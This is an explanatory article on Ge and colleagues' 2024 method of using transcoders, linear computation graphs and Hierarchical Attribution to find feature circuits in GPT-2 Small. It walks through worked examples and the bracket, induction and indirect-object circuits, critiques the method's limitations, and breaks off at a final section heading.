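# Ge et al.'s linear computation graphs for automated circuit discovery

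## What problem were Ge and colleagues trying to solve?

A linear computation graph shows how a language model reached one output. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that are active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. Its edges show how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the next. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), Ge, Zhu and colleagues built such graphs for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The six authors (Xuyang Ge, Fukang Zhu, Wentao Shu, Junxuan Wang, Zhengfu He and Xipeng Qiu) worked in the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 22 May 2024 and revised it on 21 July. It also appeared at the mechanistic interpretability workshop of ICML 2024, a large machine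 learning conference.

Ge and colleagues wanted to automatically find the few features that account for something a model computes on a single prompt, without approximating the effect of one feature on another. The resulting circuit is global, or end-to-end, if it explains the model's output, and local if it explains a feature partway through the model.

The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. By early 2024 the field had a good way of analysing attention and a promising way of finding features. Researchers could not yet combine the two because of the MLP layers, the other half of the transformer.

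### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers that reflects both the token and its position. The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and neither overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, and after layer $\ell$ it equals

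$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the updates from layer $k$. From the total at the last position the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and every layer works from whatever the earlier layers have left there. Since the stream is a plain sum, one can ask how much of it came from where.

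Attention moves information between positions. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads in each layer, 144 in all, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that each head does two jobs that one can study apart. Its QK circuit (query and key) compares pairs of positions and determines how strongly position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$. Its OV circuit (output and value) determines what the head carries over from $j$. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $x_j$ the residual stream at position $j$, the head adds

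$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The weights $A_{ij}$ come out of a softmax, a non-linear function that turns raw scores into positive weights summing to one. But suppose one runs the model once, writes down every attention weight, and runs it again with those weights frozen. What remains is multiplication by fixed matrices and addition. In the small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, so any logit splits into exact shares. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each module. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a scaling factor.)

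The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$ maps the 768 numbers to a hidden layer of 3,072 neurons, $W_2$ maps the result back to 768 numbers, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function applied to each neuron separately. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them, and they called this a major weakness of their work.

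A circuit is the part of a model's computation that does a given job. Formally, it is a subgraph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Early circuit studies of language models mostly used components as nodes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one example, whose nodes are GPT-2's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers.

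### Why heads and neurons make poor parts

Many such nodes do not have a single meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Attention heads can Have the same problem. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 Small through the ten features most closely tied to it, and warned that a head can appear to have one role when it has several. A reader may therefore learn little from a circuit diagram made of such parts, even if it is correct, because an edge from a head to an MLP shows that information passed between them but not what that information was.

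The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere, since activating one looks like slightly activating its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If GPT-2 does the same,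 its meaningful units are directions that span many neurons, and any one neuron's activation partly reflects several of them.

Ge and colleagues start from this account, which is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough dimensions, and note that the standard tools for finding features can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

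One way to find a meaningful direction is to train a probe, a classifier that detects some chosen concept such as truthfulness in the activations. A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f,$$

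$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The vector $x$ is the activation to rebuild. The encoder matrix $W_E$ and bias $b_E$ turn it into $f$, a much longer vector of feature activations. Ge and colleagues gave each SAE 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream. The decoder matrix $W_D$ holds one direction per feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which adds the squared distance between the activation and the reconstruction to the sum of the feature activations, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The sum of the activations stands in for the number of active features, which gradient descent can't minimise directly because its slope is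 zero almost everywhere. The SAE error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses.

### The gap at the MLP

Ge and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of the modules that write to the residual stream. The stream itself is then a sum of things one can name, plus errors:

$$x = \sum_{S}\Big(\sum_i f_i^S d_i^S + \varepsilon^S\Big) + p.$$

Here $S$ runs over the SAEs on earlier modules, $f_i^S$ is the activation of feature $i$ in $S$, $d_i^S$ is that feature's decoder direction, and $p$ is the position embedding. This decomposition is enough to explain a feature in an attention output. Before its ReLU, the feature's value is a linear function of the attention output. With attention weights frozen, that output is linear in the earlier residual streams, which are sums of earlier features, so each earlier feature's contribution can be computed exactly.

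A feature in an MLP's output cannot simply be divided into contributions from earlier features, because it depends on them only through $\sigma$, which acts on neurons that each mix many features. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from feature A and −1 from feature B, so its output is 1. Removing A lowers the output to 0, an effect of 1, while removing B raises it to 2, an effect of −1. These effects sum to 0 rather than 1, so they cannot be shares of the output. A real MLP layer has thousands of such neurons, and Ge and colleagues add that nothing guarantees a sparse or informative match between individual neurons and the features an SAE finds. An SAE on the MLP's output identifies the output features but doesn't show how the input features produced them.

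One earlier method, ACDC, got past this point by experiment. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the output of a graph of heads and MLPs and tests one connection at a time. It replaces the activation passing along that connection with the activation from a corrupted prompt, one in which the task is absent, and runs the model. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections for this task, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The method can handle non-linearity because it runs the model itself. But each test requires a forward pass, the results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and the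 nodes were still whole heads and MLPs. Testing connections one by one becomes far too slow when the graph grows from 156 components to tens of thousands of features per layer.

The Fudan team had its own earlier answer. In February 2024 He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced features through a 1.2-million-parameter transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They called the MLP's non-linearity a central problem. Their way round it was to write the activation function as a product of its input and a gate, which works for ReLU and its smooth relatives, and to hold the gate at whatever value it took on the input in question. A feature with activation $c_k$ and direction $d_k$ then contributes

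$$w\, W_2\left(W_1 c_k d_k \odot g(W_1 x)\right)$$

to a later feature, where $w$ is the later feature's row in the encoder, $g$ is the frozen gate and $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron. In the example above the gate is 1, so A gets 2, B gets −1, and the shares do add up to the output. What they conceal is that A is holding the gate open. He and colleagues named the quantity "Approximate Direct Contribution", which is fair.

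A month later, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made SAE features and SAE errors the nodes of a graph for Pythia-70M, another small language model, and estimated each node's effect from gradients. Measuring the true effect of changing a node from $a$ to $a'$ on an output measure $m$ takes a separate run of the model for each node. The estimate $\nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$ takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together, but it can be wrong where the function is nonlinear. In the example, setting A to zero lowers the output by 1, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of 2. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used gradients from ten points between the two values, which was slower but more accurate.

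### The transcoder

Ge and colleagues objected to both feature-based methods on the same ground, that each puts a linear approximation in place of a non-linear function at the moment of assigning credit. They chose to replace the MLP beforehand with something easier to trace. The replacement is an SAE with one change to its loss:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

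The input $x$ is now the activation just before the MLP, and the target $y$ is the MLP's output. An ordinary SAE rebuilds what it receives. This one has to predict what the MLP would have produced, and to do so through a handful of active features. The May version of the paper calls it a "skip SAE". In the July version, as in their workshop abstract, Ge and colleagues call it a transcoder, the name that Dunefsky and colleagues also gave to the device that year and that has stuck. (A "skip transcoder" is a later and different thing, with an added linear bypass.)

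With a transcoder, an MLP feature takes its input directly from the residual stream. Only the linear step $W_E x + b_E$ and one ReLU separate it from the features upstream, so the graph can have linear edges and be pruned quickly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that an MLP made of ReLU neurons would also be linear on a given prompt if one ignored the inactive neurons, but they wanted linearity in units that a person can interpret.

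A transcoder, however, only approximates its MLP. Ge and colleagues assigned credit exactly, but only within this substitute. He and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, kept the original MLP and approximated the credit. Which approach is better depends on how much of the MLP's output the transcoder misses and on whether its features correspond to steps in the original MLP's computation.

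## How does the method turn GPT-2 into a linear graph and cut out a circuit?

The method starts from one prompt and one target, either the logit of a chosen next token or the activation of a chosen feature. Ge and colleagues run GPT-2 Small on the prompt with transcoders in place of the MLPs, and record every attention weight and every feature activation at each token position. They make each active feature a node and compute the edges from the trained weights and the recorded attention. They then prune the graph in one backward pass and separately examine why the important attention heads attended where they did.

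Even a short prompt gives a graph too large to read. The averages Ge and colleagues report imply about 1,850 active features per token across the 12 attention SAEs and 12 transcoders, so a 14-token sentence has roughly 26,000 nodes.

### From features to edges

Suppose that transcoder feature $n$ reads the residual stream $x$. Before its ReLU, its value is the dot product of its encoder row $e_n$ with the stream, plus its encoder bias $b_n$. Writing the stream out as a sum of features, SAE errors and the position embedding gives

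$$e_n\cdot x + b_n = \sum_m f_m\,(d_m\cdot e_n) + \sum_S \varepsilon^S\cdot e_n + p\cdot e_n + b_n.$$

Feature $m$ therefore contributes $f_m\,(d_m\cdot e_n)$ to feature $n$. The dot product is the edge weight, and measures how well the direction that $m$ writes aligns with the direction that $n$ reads. If $m$ has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to $n$ when the dot product is 0.5 and subtracts 2 when it is −0.5.

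Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, arrived at the same formula. They stressed that the activation depends on the prompt, while the dot product depends only on trained weights. The original MLP can't be split this way, because the effect of one feature on another through its neurons changes with the input. With a transcoder, a researcher can learn something about a feature without running a prompt. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate one feature in GPT-2 Small's first transcoder. The top tokens were pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish, such as "kowski" and "zyk".

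A feature in an attention output can also draw on other token positions, through the OV circuits of the heads. If feature $m$ is active at position $j$ and attention feature $n$ is active at position $i$, the edge weight is

$$k_{m,n} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\;\, e_n\cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, d_m,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads in the layer. Each head has its own term, so one can also see which head carried the contribution. For a logit, the vector that the model uses to score that token takes the place of $e_n$.

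### Why a head attends where it does

These edges take the attention weights as given. A feature that matters only because it draws a head's attention to the right word gets no credit for it in the graph. Ge and colleagues handle this in a second step, after pruning, by explaining the scores that go into the softmax. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is, up to a fixed scaling,

$$S_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = \sum_{m,n} f_m f_n\,(W_Q d_m)\cdot(W_K d_n) + \dots$$

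Here $m$ runs over the features at position $i$ and $n$ over those at position $j$, and the dots stand for terms involving errors, position embeddings or biases. The score is bilinear (linear in either stream when the other is fixed), so it splits exactly into shares that each belong to a pair of features. A typical finding would be that a head attends from $i$ to $j$ mostly because one feature at $i$ matches another at $j$.

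Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this treats one attention head as two separate problems. A pair's share of the score can also mislead. Softmax depends only on the differences between positions' scores, so a pair that adds the same amount to every score changes no attention weight, however large its share. The largest pairs are good candidates for an explanation, but it is worth comparing them with the pairs at other positions.

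### What "strictly linear" means

Ge and colleagues describe the graph as "strictly linear". This is true of one input at a time, with attention patterns fixed, and it leaves a ReLU inside each feature. In the May version of the paper the activation of a node $u$ is simply the weighted sum of the nodes that feed it:

$$a_u = \sum_{v\to u} k_{v,u}\,a_v.$$

The July version puts a ReLU around the sum. The two equations give the same result on the prompt itself, because the graph contains only active features and a ReLU doesn't change positive numbers.

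The linear graph and the model can give different results once something is changed, because removing a node may push a later feature's sum below zero, where the ReLU replaces it with zero. He and colleagues had this problem with neurons, and the transcoder does not remove it. The transcoder does make each gate belong to a single feature, which a person may be able to interpret, instead of to one of thousands of neurons. The edges give exact shares for this prompt, but those shares need not match the effect of deleting a node. The graph also doesn't show when one feature pushes another down to zero, because the inactive feature is not a node.

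Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each module, is the other non-linear step. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that all of it folds into the neighbouring weights except the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the residual stream vector.

Ge and colleagues deal with layer normalisation only through a general recipe in an appendix. For any function of the form $f(x) = W(x)\,x + b$, they compute $W(x)$ on the prompt, hold it constant, and attribute $W(x)\,v_i$ to each part $v_i$ of the input. They concede that this is trivial unless one also explains how the parts determine $W(x)$ or shows that $W(x)$ barely varies. They explain this for attention, through the QK scores, but do neither for layer normalisation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) were more explicit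 about a later version of the idea. They list normalisation denominators among the things they freeze, and specify that a feature is linear only before its activation function.

Freezing $\sigma$ at its measured value keeps the shares adding up to the right total, but it can badly misestimate the effect of removing a part. Baroni and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 stretches of text. They compared each head's share of the correct token's logit, calculated with $\sigma$ frozen, to the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and let $\sigma$ adjust. The two differed on average by 49 per cent of the true effect. In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the difference was zero. The relative error need not be any smaller for a single feature, even though a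 feature is much smaller than a head, because its effect on $\sigma$ shrinks roughly in proportion to its size.

### Are the edges the same for every input?

In the July version, Ge and colleagues claim "edge invariance", meaning that the connection between two features stays the same across inputs. This is true of the dot product $d_m\cdot e_n$, but the effective weight is that dot product divided by $\sigma$, which changes with the token and the prompt. They also rescale the activations going into their SAEs and transcoders to a fixed norm, which has much the same effect. An edge through attention varies far more, because it includes the attention weight, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

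For edges within one token position, a weaker claim holds. All the edges into a given transcoder feature share the same $\sigma$, so their signs and relative sizes stay the same across inputs, even though their absolute sizes do not. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that $\sigma$ varies little between inputs in GPT-2 Small, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, where it tends to be much larger. Yet when Heimersheim replaced every $\sigma$ with a constant average at once, the model broke irreparably. The replacement worked only when he made it gradually and fine-tuned the model along the way. A graph with constant edges would therefore not be a working copy of GPT-2, so Dunefsky and colleagues multiply by a scaling constant measured from the activations.

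### Hierarchical Attribution

When only a few nodes are involved, Ge and colleagues read the direct contributions by hand. For anything larger they give each node $v$ an attribution score with respect to the target $t$:

$$\mathrm{attr}_{v,t} = a_v\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}.$$

The gradient is the change in the target per unit of $v$, along all routes from $v$ to $t$. (The definition as printed has the gradient upside down, as the derivative of the node with respect to the target. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has it the right way round.)

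The standard approach is to compute all the scores in one backward pass and then discard every node below a threshold $\tau$. The trouble is that a node may owe its score to routes that run through discarded nodes. Hierarchical Attribution makes the cuts during the backward pass instead:

1. Remove the SAE errors and set the target's gradient to 1.
2. Work backwards from the target, reaching each node only after all the nodes that it feeds.
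3. Compute the node's gradient by taking each node it feeds, multiplying that node's gradient by the edge weight, and adding up the results.
4. Multiply the gradient by the node's activation. If the score is below $\tau$, cut the node and set its gradient to zero.
5. After the last node, take the nodes that remain as the circuit.

A cut node has a gradient of zero, so it adds nothing to the attribution scores of the earlier nodes that feed into it. The whole procedure takes one forward and one backward pass.

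Linearity also gives Ge and colleagues a cheap way to measure how much a circuit explains. They prove that the target's activation equals the sum of the scores of the leaf nodes, which are the nodes with no incoming edges:

$$a_t = \sum_{v\ \text{a leaf}} \mathrm{attr}_{v,t}.$$

The proof starts with $a_t$ as the weighted sum of the nodes that feed it, then replaces each of those nodes with its own weighted sum, and so on. Because the graph has no cycles, this ends with only leaves in the sum. Each leaf's coefficient is the product of the edge weights along a path to the target, summed over all such paths, which equals the gradient $\partial a_t/\partial a_v$. The same argument applies to a pruned graph, as long as the gradients are computed within it. Dividing the pruned graph's leaf sum by the target's original activation gives the proportion of that activation the circuit recovers.

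Ge and colleagues see another advantage in not having to disable any part of the model. When researchers disable one part, other parts may compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes attention heads in GPT-2 Small that start copying a name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. The leaf sum avoids this complication, but it measures only how much of the target's value came through the circuit on a single run. Researchers who want to know whether the model would still work without the parts outside the circuit have to disable those parts and test it.

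### A worked example

Take a small graph with three leaves, $x=2$, $z=3$ and $s=1$. Node $u$ copies $x$ and feeds the target $t$ with weight 1. Nodes $w_1$ and $w_2$ both copy $z$, and each feeds $t$ with weight 0.1. Leaf $s$ feeds $t$ directly with weight −0.5. The target is then

$$t = 2 + 0.3 + 0.3 - 0.5 = 2.1.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the two methods give these results:

| Node | Activation | Score in the full graph | Standard pruning | Hierarchical Attribution |
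|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 2 | 2.0 | keep | keep |
| $x$ | 2 | 2.0 | keep | keep |
| $w_1$ | 3 | 0.3 | cut | cut |
| $w_2$ | 3 | 0.3 | cut | cut |
| $z$ | 3 | 0.6 | keep | cut |
| $s$ | 1 | −0.5 | cut | cut |

Standard pruning keeps $z$ because its two weak routes add up to 0.6, but it cuts both routes and leaves $z$ connected to nothing. Hierarchical Attribution cuts $w_1$ and $w_2$ before it reaches $z$, so $z$ then has a gradient of zero. The resulting circuit is tidier, but this doesn't show that $z$ was unimportant, because $z$ had the second-largest influence of any leaf, split between two weak routes.

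The only leaf left is $x$, with a score of 2.0, so the circuit recovers 2.0 out of 2.1, or about 95 per cent. A high recovery does not guarantee that little is missing. Here the circuit has lost a positive influence of 0.6 and a negative one of 0.5, and the figure is high only because they nearly cancel. Adding $s$ back would make the circuit a more complete account of the target but lower its recovery to 1.5 out of 2.1, or about 71 per cent.

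### What the pruning and the proof leave out

Some further limits can be inferred from the algorithm and equations, though Ge and colleagues do not report them. First, the algorithm requires a positive threshold, so it cuts every node that, like $s$, lowers the target on balance, however strong its effect. Marks and colleagues avoid this by comparing the absolute size of each effect with the threshold.

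GPT-2 Small contains components that work against its own answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Some heads copy the right name to the output, and others, called Negative Name Mover Heads, make that name less likely, perhaps to reduce the penalty when the model is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) treats finding two of these negative heads as a key advantage of its method over ACDC, because they affect the model's confidence.

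If the target is the logit of "Mary", Hierarchical Attribution will cut any feature whose net effect is to lower that logit. It will also miss a feature that helps only by weakening one of these suppressors, because the feature's attribution would have to pass through a node the method has already cut. Suppression can still appear as a negative edge between two nodes kept for other reasons. Ge and colleagues did find suppressing features in their bracket circuit, but by inspecting direct contributions by hand.

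The proof also leaves out the encoder biases. Ge and colleagues removed the decoder biases to simplify circuit analysis, but their SAEs and transcoders still have an encoder bias, $b_E$. Their general recipe counts a bias as a separate contribution, yet the May node equation and their list of leaves both omit it. If $u$ in the example had a bias of −0.5, its activation would be 1.5 and the target would be 1.6, but the leaf scores would still add up to 2.1.

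The remedy is known from work on image classifiers. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that a ReLU network without biases equals its gradient multiplied by its input, and that a network with biases needs an extra term for each of them. In the notation used here, the complete sum is

$$a_t = \sum_{v\ \text{a leaf}} a_v\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v} + \sum_{u\ \text{not a leaf}} b_u\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_u}.$$

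With the extra term, the modified example comes to 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6, as it should. Dunefsky and colleagues ignore the encoder bias when they derive the edge between two features, but they count bias vectors as leaves when they trace whole paths, so their totals add up. Ge and colleagues' omission is easy to fix, but it can make a recovery figure too high or too low.

The SAE errors are harder to deal with. Ge and colleagues remove them at the start because nobody can interpret them, though they note that the errors tend to help the model's performance. The explanation therefore omits whatever the errors contribute to the target. Depending on the layer, the transcoders miss 6 to 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output. Marks and colleagues, who kept errors as nodes, found that removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model. Removing the errors from attention and MLP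 outputs, the kind in Ge and colleagues' graph, did less damage.

Treating an SAE error as a leaf is also only a convention, because the model computes the activation behind it from earlier layers. An early feature may therefore have influenced the target through the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder missed, and the graph has no edge for that influence. The method could measure the size of this gap with almost no extra compute, since one backward pass can score the errors before anyone removes them.

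## What did the method find in GPT-2, and how strong is the evidence?

Ge and colleagues traced circuits for three behaviours in GPT-2 Small: tracking brackets, repeating an earlier sequence (induction), and completing a sentence about Mary, John and a bag (indirect object identification). The bracket and induction circuits are local, while the indirect object identification circuits are end-to-end. All of them depend on how well the SAEs and transcoders approximate GPT-2's own activations.

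### The quality of the stand-ins

Ge and colleagues trained each SAE and transcoder on 1 billion tokens of web text, which took about 20 hours on one A100 GPU. They then deleted features that were weak or active on fewer than one token in a million. Finally, they retrained the decoders and rescaled the features, because the sparsity penalty makes activations too small. This correction affects the circuits because every share in the graph is an activation multiplied by a weight.

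| | Variance explained | Active features per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 attention SAEs | 69.2–92.3% | 23–127 | 85.5–99.2% |
| 12 transcoders | 72.8–94.2% | 20–95 | 77.3–99.7% |

The last column measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 100 per cent means it predicts as well as before, and 0 per cent means it does no better than with the activation removed. Both kinds of reconstruction score best in the first layer and worst in the last, where replacing the MLP with the transcoder harms prediction almost a quarter as much as removing the MLP.

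These figures come from replacing one activation at a time. A circuit that runs through the whole model relies on up to 24 replacements at once, and a small error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. The single-layer scores therefore don't guarantee a minimum accuracy for the complete graph.

### The pruning test

Ge and colleagues compared Hierarchical Attribution with standard pruning on 20 IOI prompts at 30 thresholds. At each threshold they counted the remaining nodes and measured how much of the target logit the pruned graph recovered. Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the logit with the same number of nodes.

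Part of this advantage follows from the design of the two methods, because only standard pruning keeps stranded nodes, like $z$ in the worked example, which add to the count but contribute nothing to the recovered logit. The result is a good reason to prefer the method for drawing compact graphs. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 relies on the nodes the method keeps, because the same linear graph is used both to prune nodes and to measure success.

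### Brackets

Ge and colleagues found one feature in the second layer's attention output that is active inside square brackets and another that is active inside round ones. Both become more active as the nesting gets deeper. To see what drives the square-bracket feature, they computed the direct contributions of earlier features to it at each number in the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4".

The main positive input came from an opening-bracket feature in the first MLP's transcoder. It supplied 104.1 per cent of the activation at the "1"s, 102.6 per cent at the "2" and 314.2 per cent at the "3". Shares can exceed 100 per cent because other inputs are negative. By the "3", one bracket has closed, and a closing-bracket feature lowers the total.

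On average, 83.8 per cent of the positive contribution passed through a single attention head, head 1.1 (the second head of the second layer, since numbering starts at zero). The suppression passed through the same head. This head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mostly because of a constant bias. Its attention to an opening bracket starts strong and fades as the text goes on, so nearer brackets count for more.

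The feature that appears to count open brackets is therefore closer to a running tally that decays with distance. If so, it should weaken inside a very long bracket even though the bracket is still open. One short template cannot test this prediction, but the mechanism is simple enough for a researcher to check directly.

### Induction

Induction is a model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence as it went before, predicting "B" after "A B … A". Ge and colleagues studied it in the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." They chose an attention-output feature that is active on the second "Web" and raises the logit of "M".

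Most of its activation came from features at the first "M". One feature in the first MLP's transcoder supplied 35.0 per cent, and seven others, which indicate either an "M" or a single capital letter, supplied 33.0 per cent. Attention head 5.1 carried most of the information from the first "M" to the second "Web".

To explain why head 5.1 attended to that "M", Ge and colleagues split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The leading pairs each joined a "Web" feature at the current position to a feature at the earlier "M" that means "the previous token was Web". The feature at "M" comes mainly from head 2.2, which attends to the previous token. First-layer features that draw on the position embeddings help head 2.2 find that token. These steps form a complete chain from token positions to the copied letter, whereas a study at the level of heads would not have identified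 the information passed at each step.

The choice of head 5.1 fits later evidence. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found that it specializes in long repeats, where at least two tokens before the predicted one match earlier text. For the "M" in "WebM", the matching tokens are " in" and "Web". Changing the earlier of the two matching tokens in natural examples of long repeats reduced the head's average attention to the expected position from 0.55 to 0.05. Another induction head, 5.5, still gave that position 0.43.

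This also suggests that the explanation is incomplete. If " in" were replaced with a different word, the match on "Web" would be just as good, but head 5.1 would probably stop attending to the "M". The features for " in" should therefore matter, perhaps through pairs with smaller shares of the score. Splitting the score on one prompt shows which pairs are large, but testing which ones the head's attention depends on requires changing the prompt.

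### Two routes to "Mary"

For IOI, Ge and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, one beginning "When John and Mary went to the store" and the other "When Mary and John went to the store". Both end with "John gave the bag to", and the answer to both is "Mary". Earlier work had pooled the two name orders, but Hierarchical Attribution produced a different circuit for each.

When John comes first, the circuit works as follows:

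1. At "Mary", one feature indicates the name and another indicates that the previous token was "and". Together they activate a "consecutive entity" feature, which marks the second item in a pair of the form "A and B".
2. At the second "John", an induction step matches the name to its first occurrence and brings over information from the token after it. The resulting feature means that this name was followed by "and" earlier.
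3. At "to", one feature indicates that a person or thing is likely to come next. An association feature combines this with the information from the second "John", and so represents a request for whatever followed "and".
4. In a name mover head, the association feature at "to" matches the consecutive entity feature at "Mary". The head attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

The same route cannot work when Mary comes first, because GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens and so nothing computed at "Mary" can reflect the "and" after it. Instead, "Mary" activates a "centred entity" feature, which is active on the first mention of a seemingly important name or object. At the token after the first "John", another feature indicates that an "A and B" pair has just appeared, and the induction step carries this information to the second "John". At "to", this information suppresses the consecutive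 entity association and activates one for centred entities. The name mover head then attends to "Mary" and copies it as before.

The second route is less precise, because a centred entity feature marks a name as prominent but not as part of the pair. Ge and colleagues consider this reasonable, since another prominent name before "Mary" could also be a correct answer. Testing this prediction on prompts with three names would be a good way to check whether the feature's label is accurate.

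### Do the heads match?

*Interpretability in the Wild* had already found 26 heads involved in IOI by replacing activations and observing how the output changed. Ge and colleagues report that their circuits closely agree with those findings. The table lists all 26 heads alongside the features that have the same function.

| Class of head | Heads | Corresponding features in Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
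| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "Preceding" features |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Features bringing "and" information to the second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Association features at "to" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover features |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | None among those listed as pivotal |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | None |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | None |

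Four classes, with 13 heads in total, have clear counterparts and form the main path of the computation. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the subject, "John". The induction circuit for "WebM" shares head 2.2 with this list but not head 5.1. That makes sense, because only one token repeats before the relevant position in an IOI prompt. Ge and colleagues knew the earlier circuit and borrowed its vocabulary, so the comparison was not blind, but their pruning algorithm did not use that circuit.

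Two of the three gaps are easy to explain. The backup heads do little until someone disables the name movers, and Hierarchical Attribution discards anything that lowers the target, which includes the negative heads. The absence of duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, is more serious because the circuit relies heavily on them. *Interpretability in the Wild* measured success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The 26-head circuit scored 3.10 on average, and without the three duplicate token heads it scored 0.60.

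The features also leave out part of the information that the S-inhibition heads send. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that these heads send both the position of the first "John" and the name to avoid. The position signal accounts for about 2.3 points of the logit difference, and the name signal for about 1. The two routes through "and" explain the position signal but have no obvious equivalent of the name signal.

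### Does "and" really matter?

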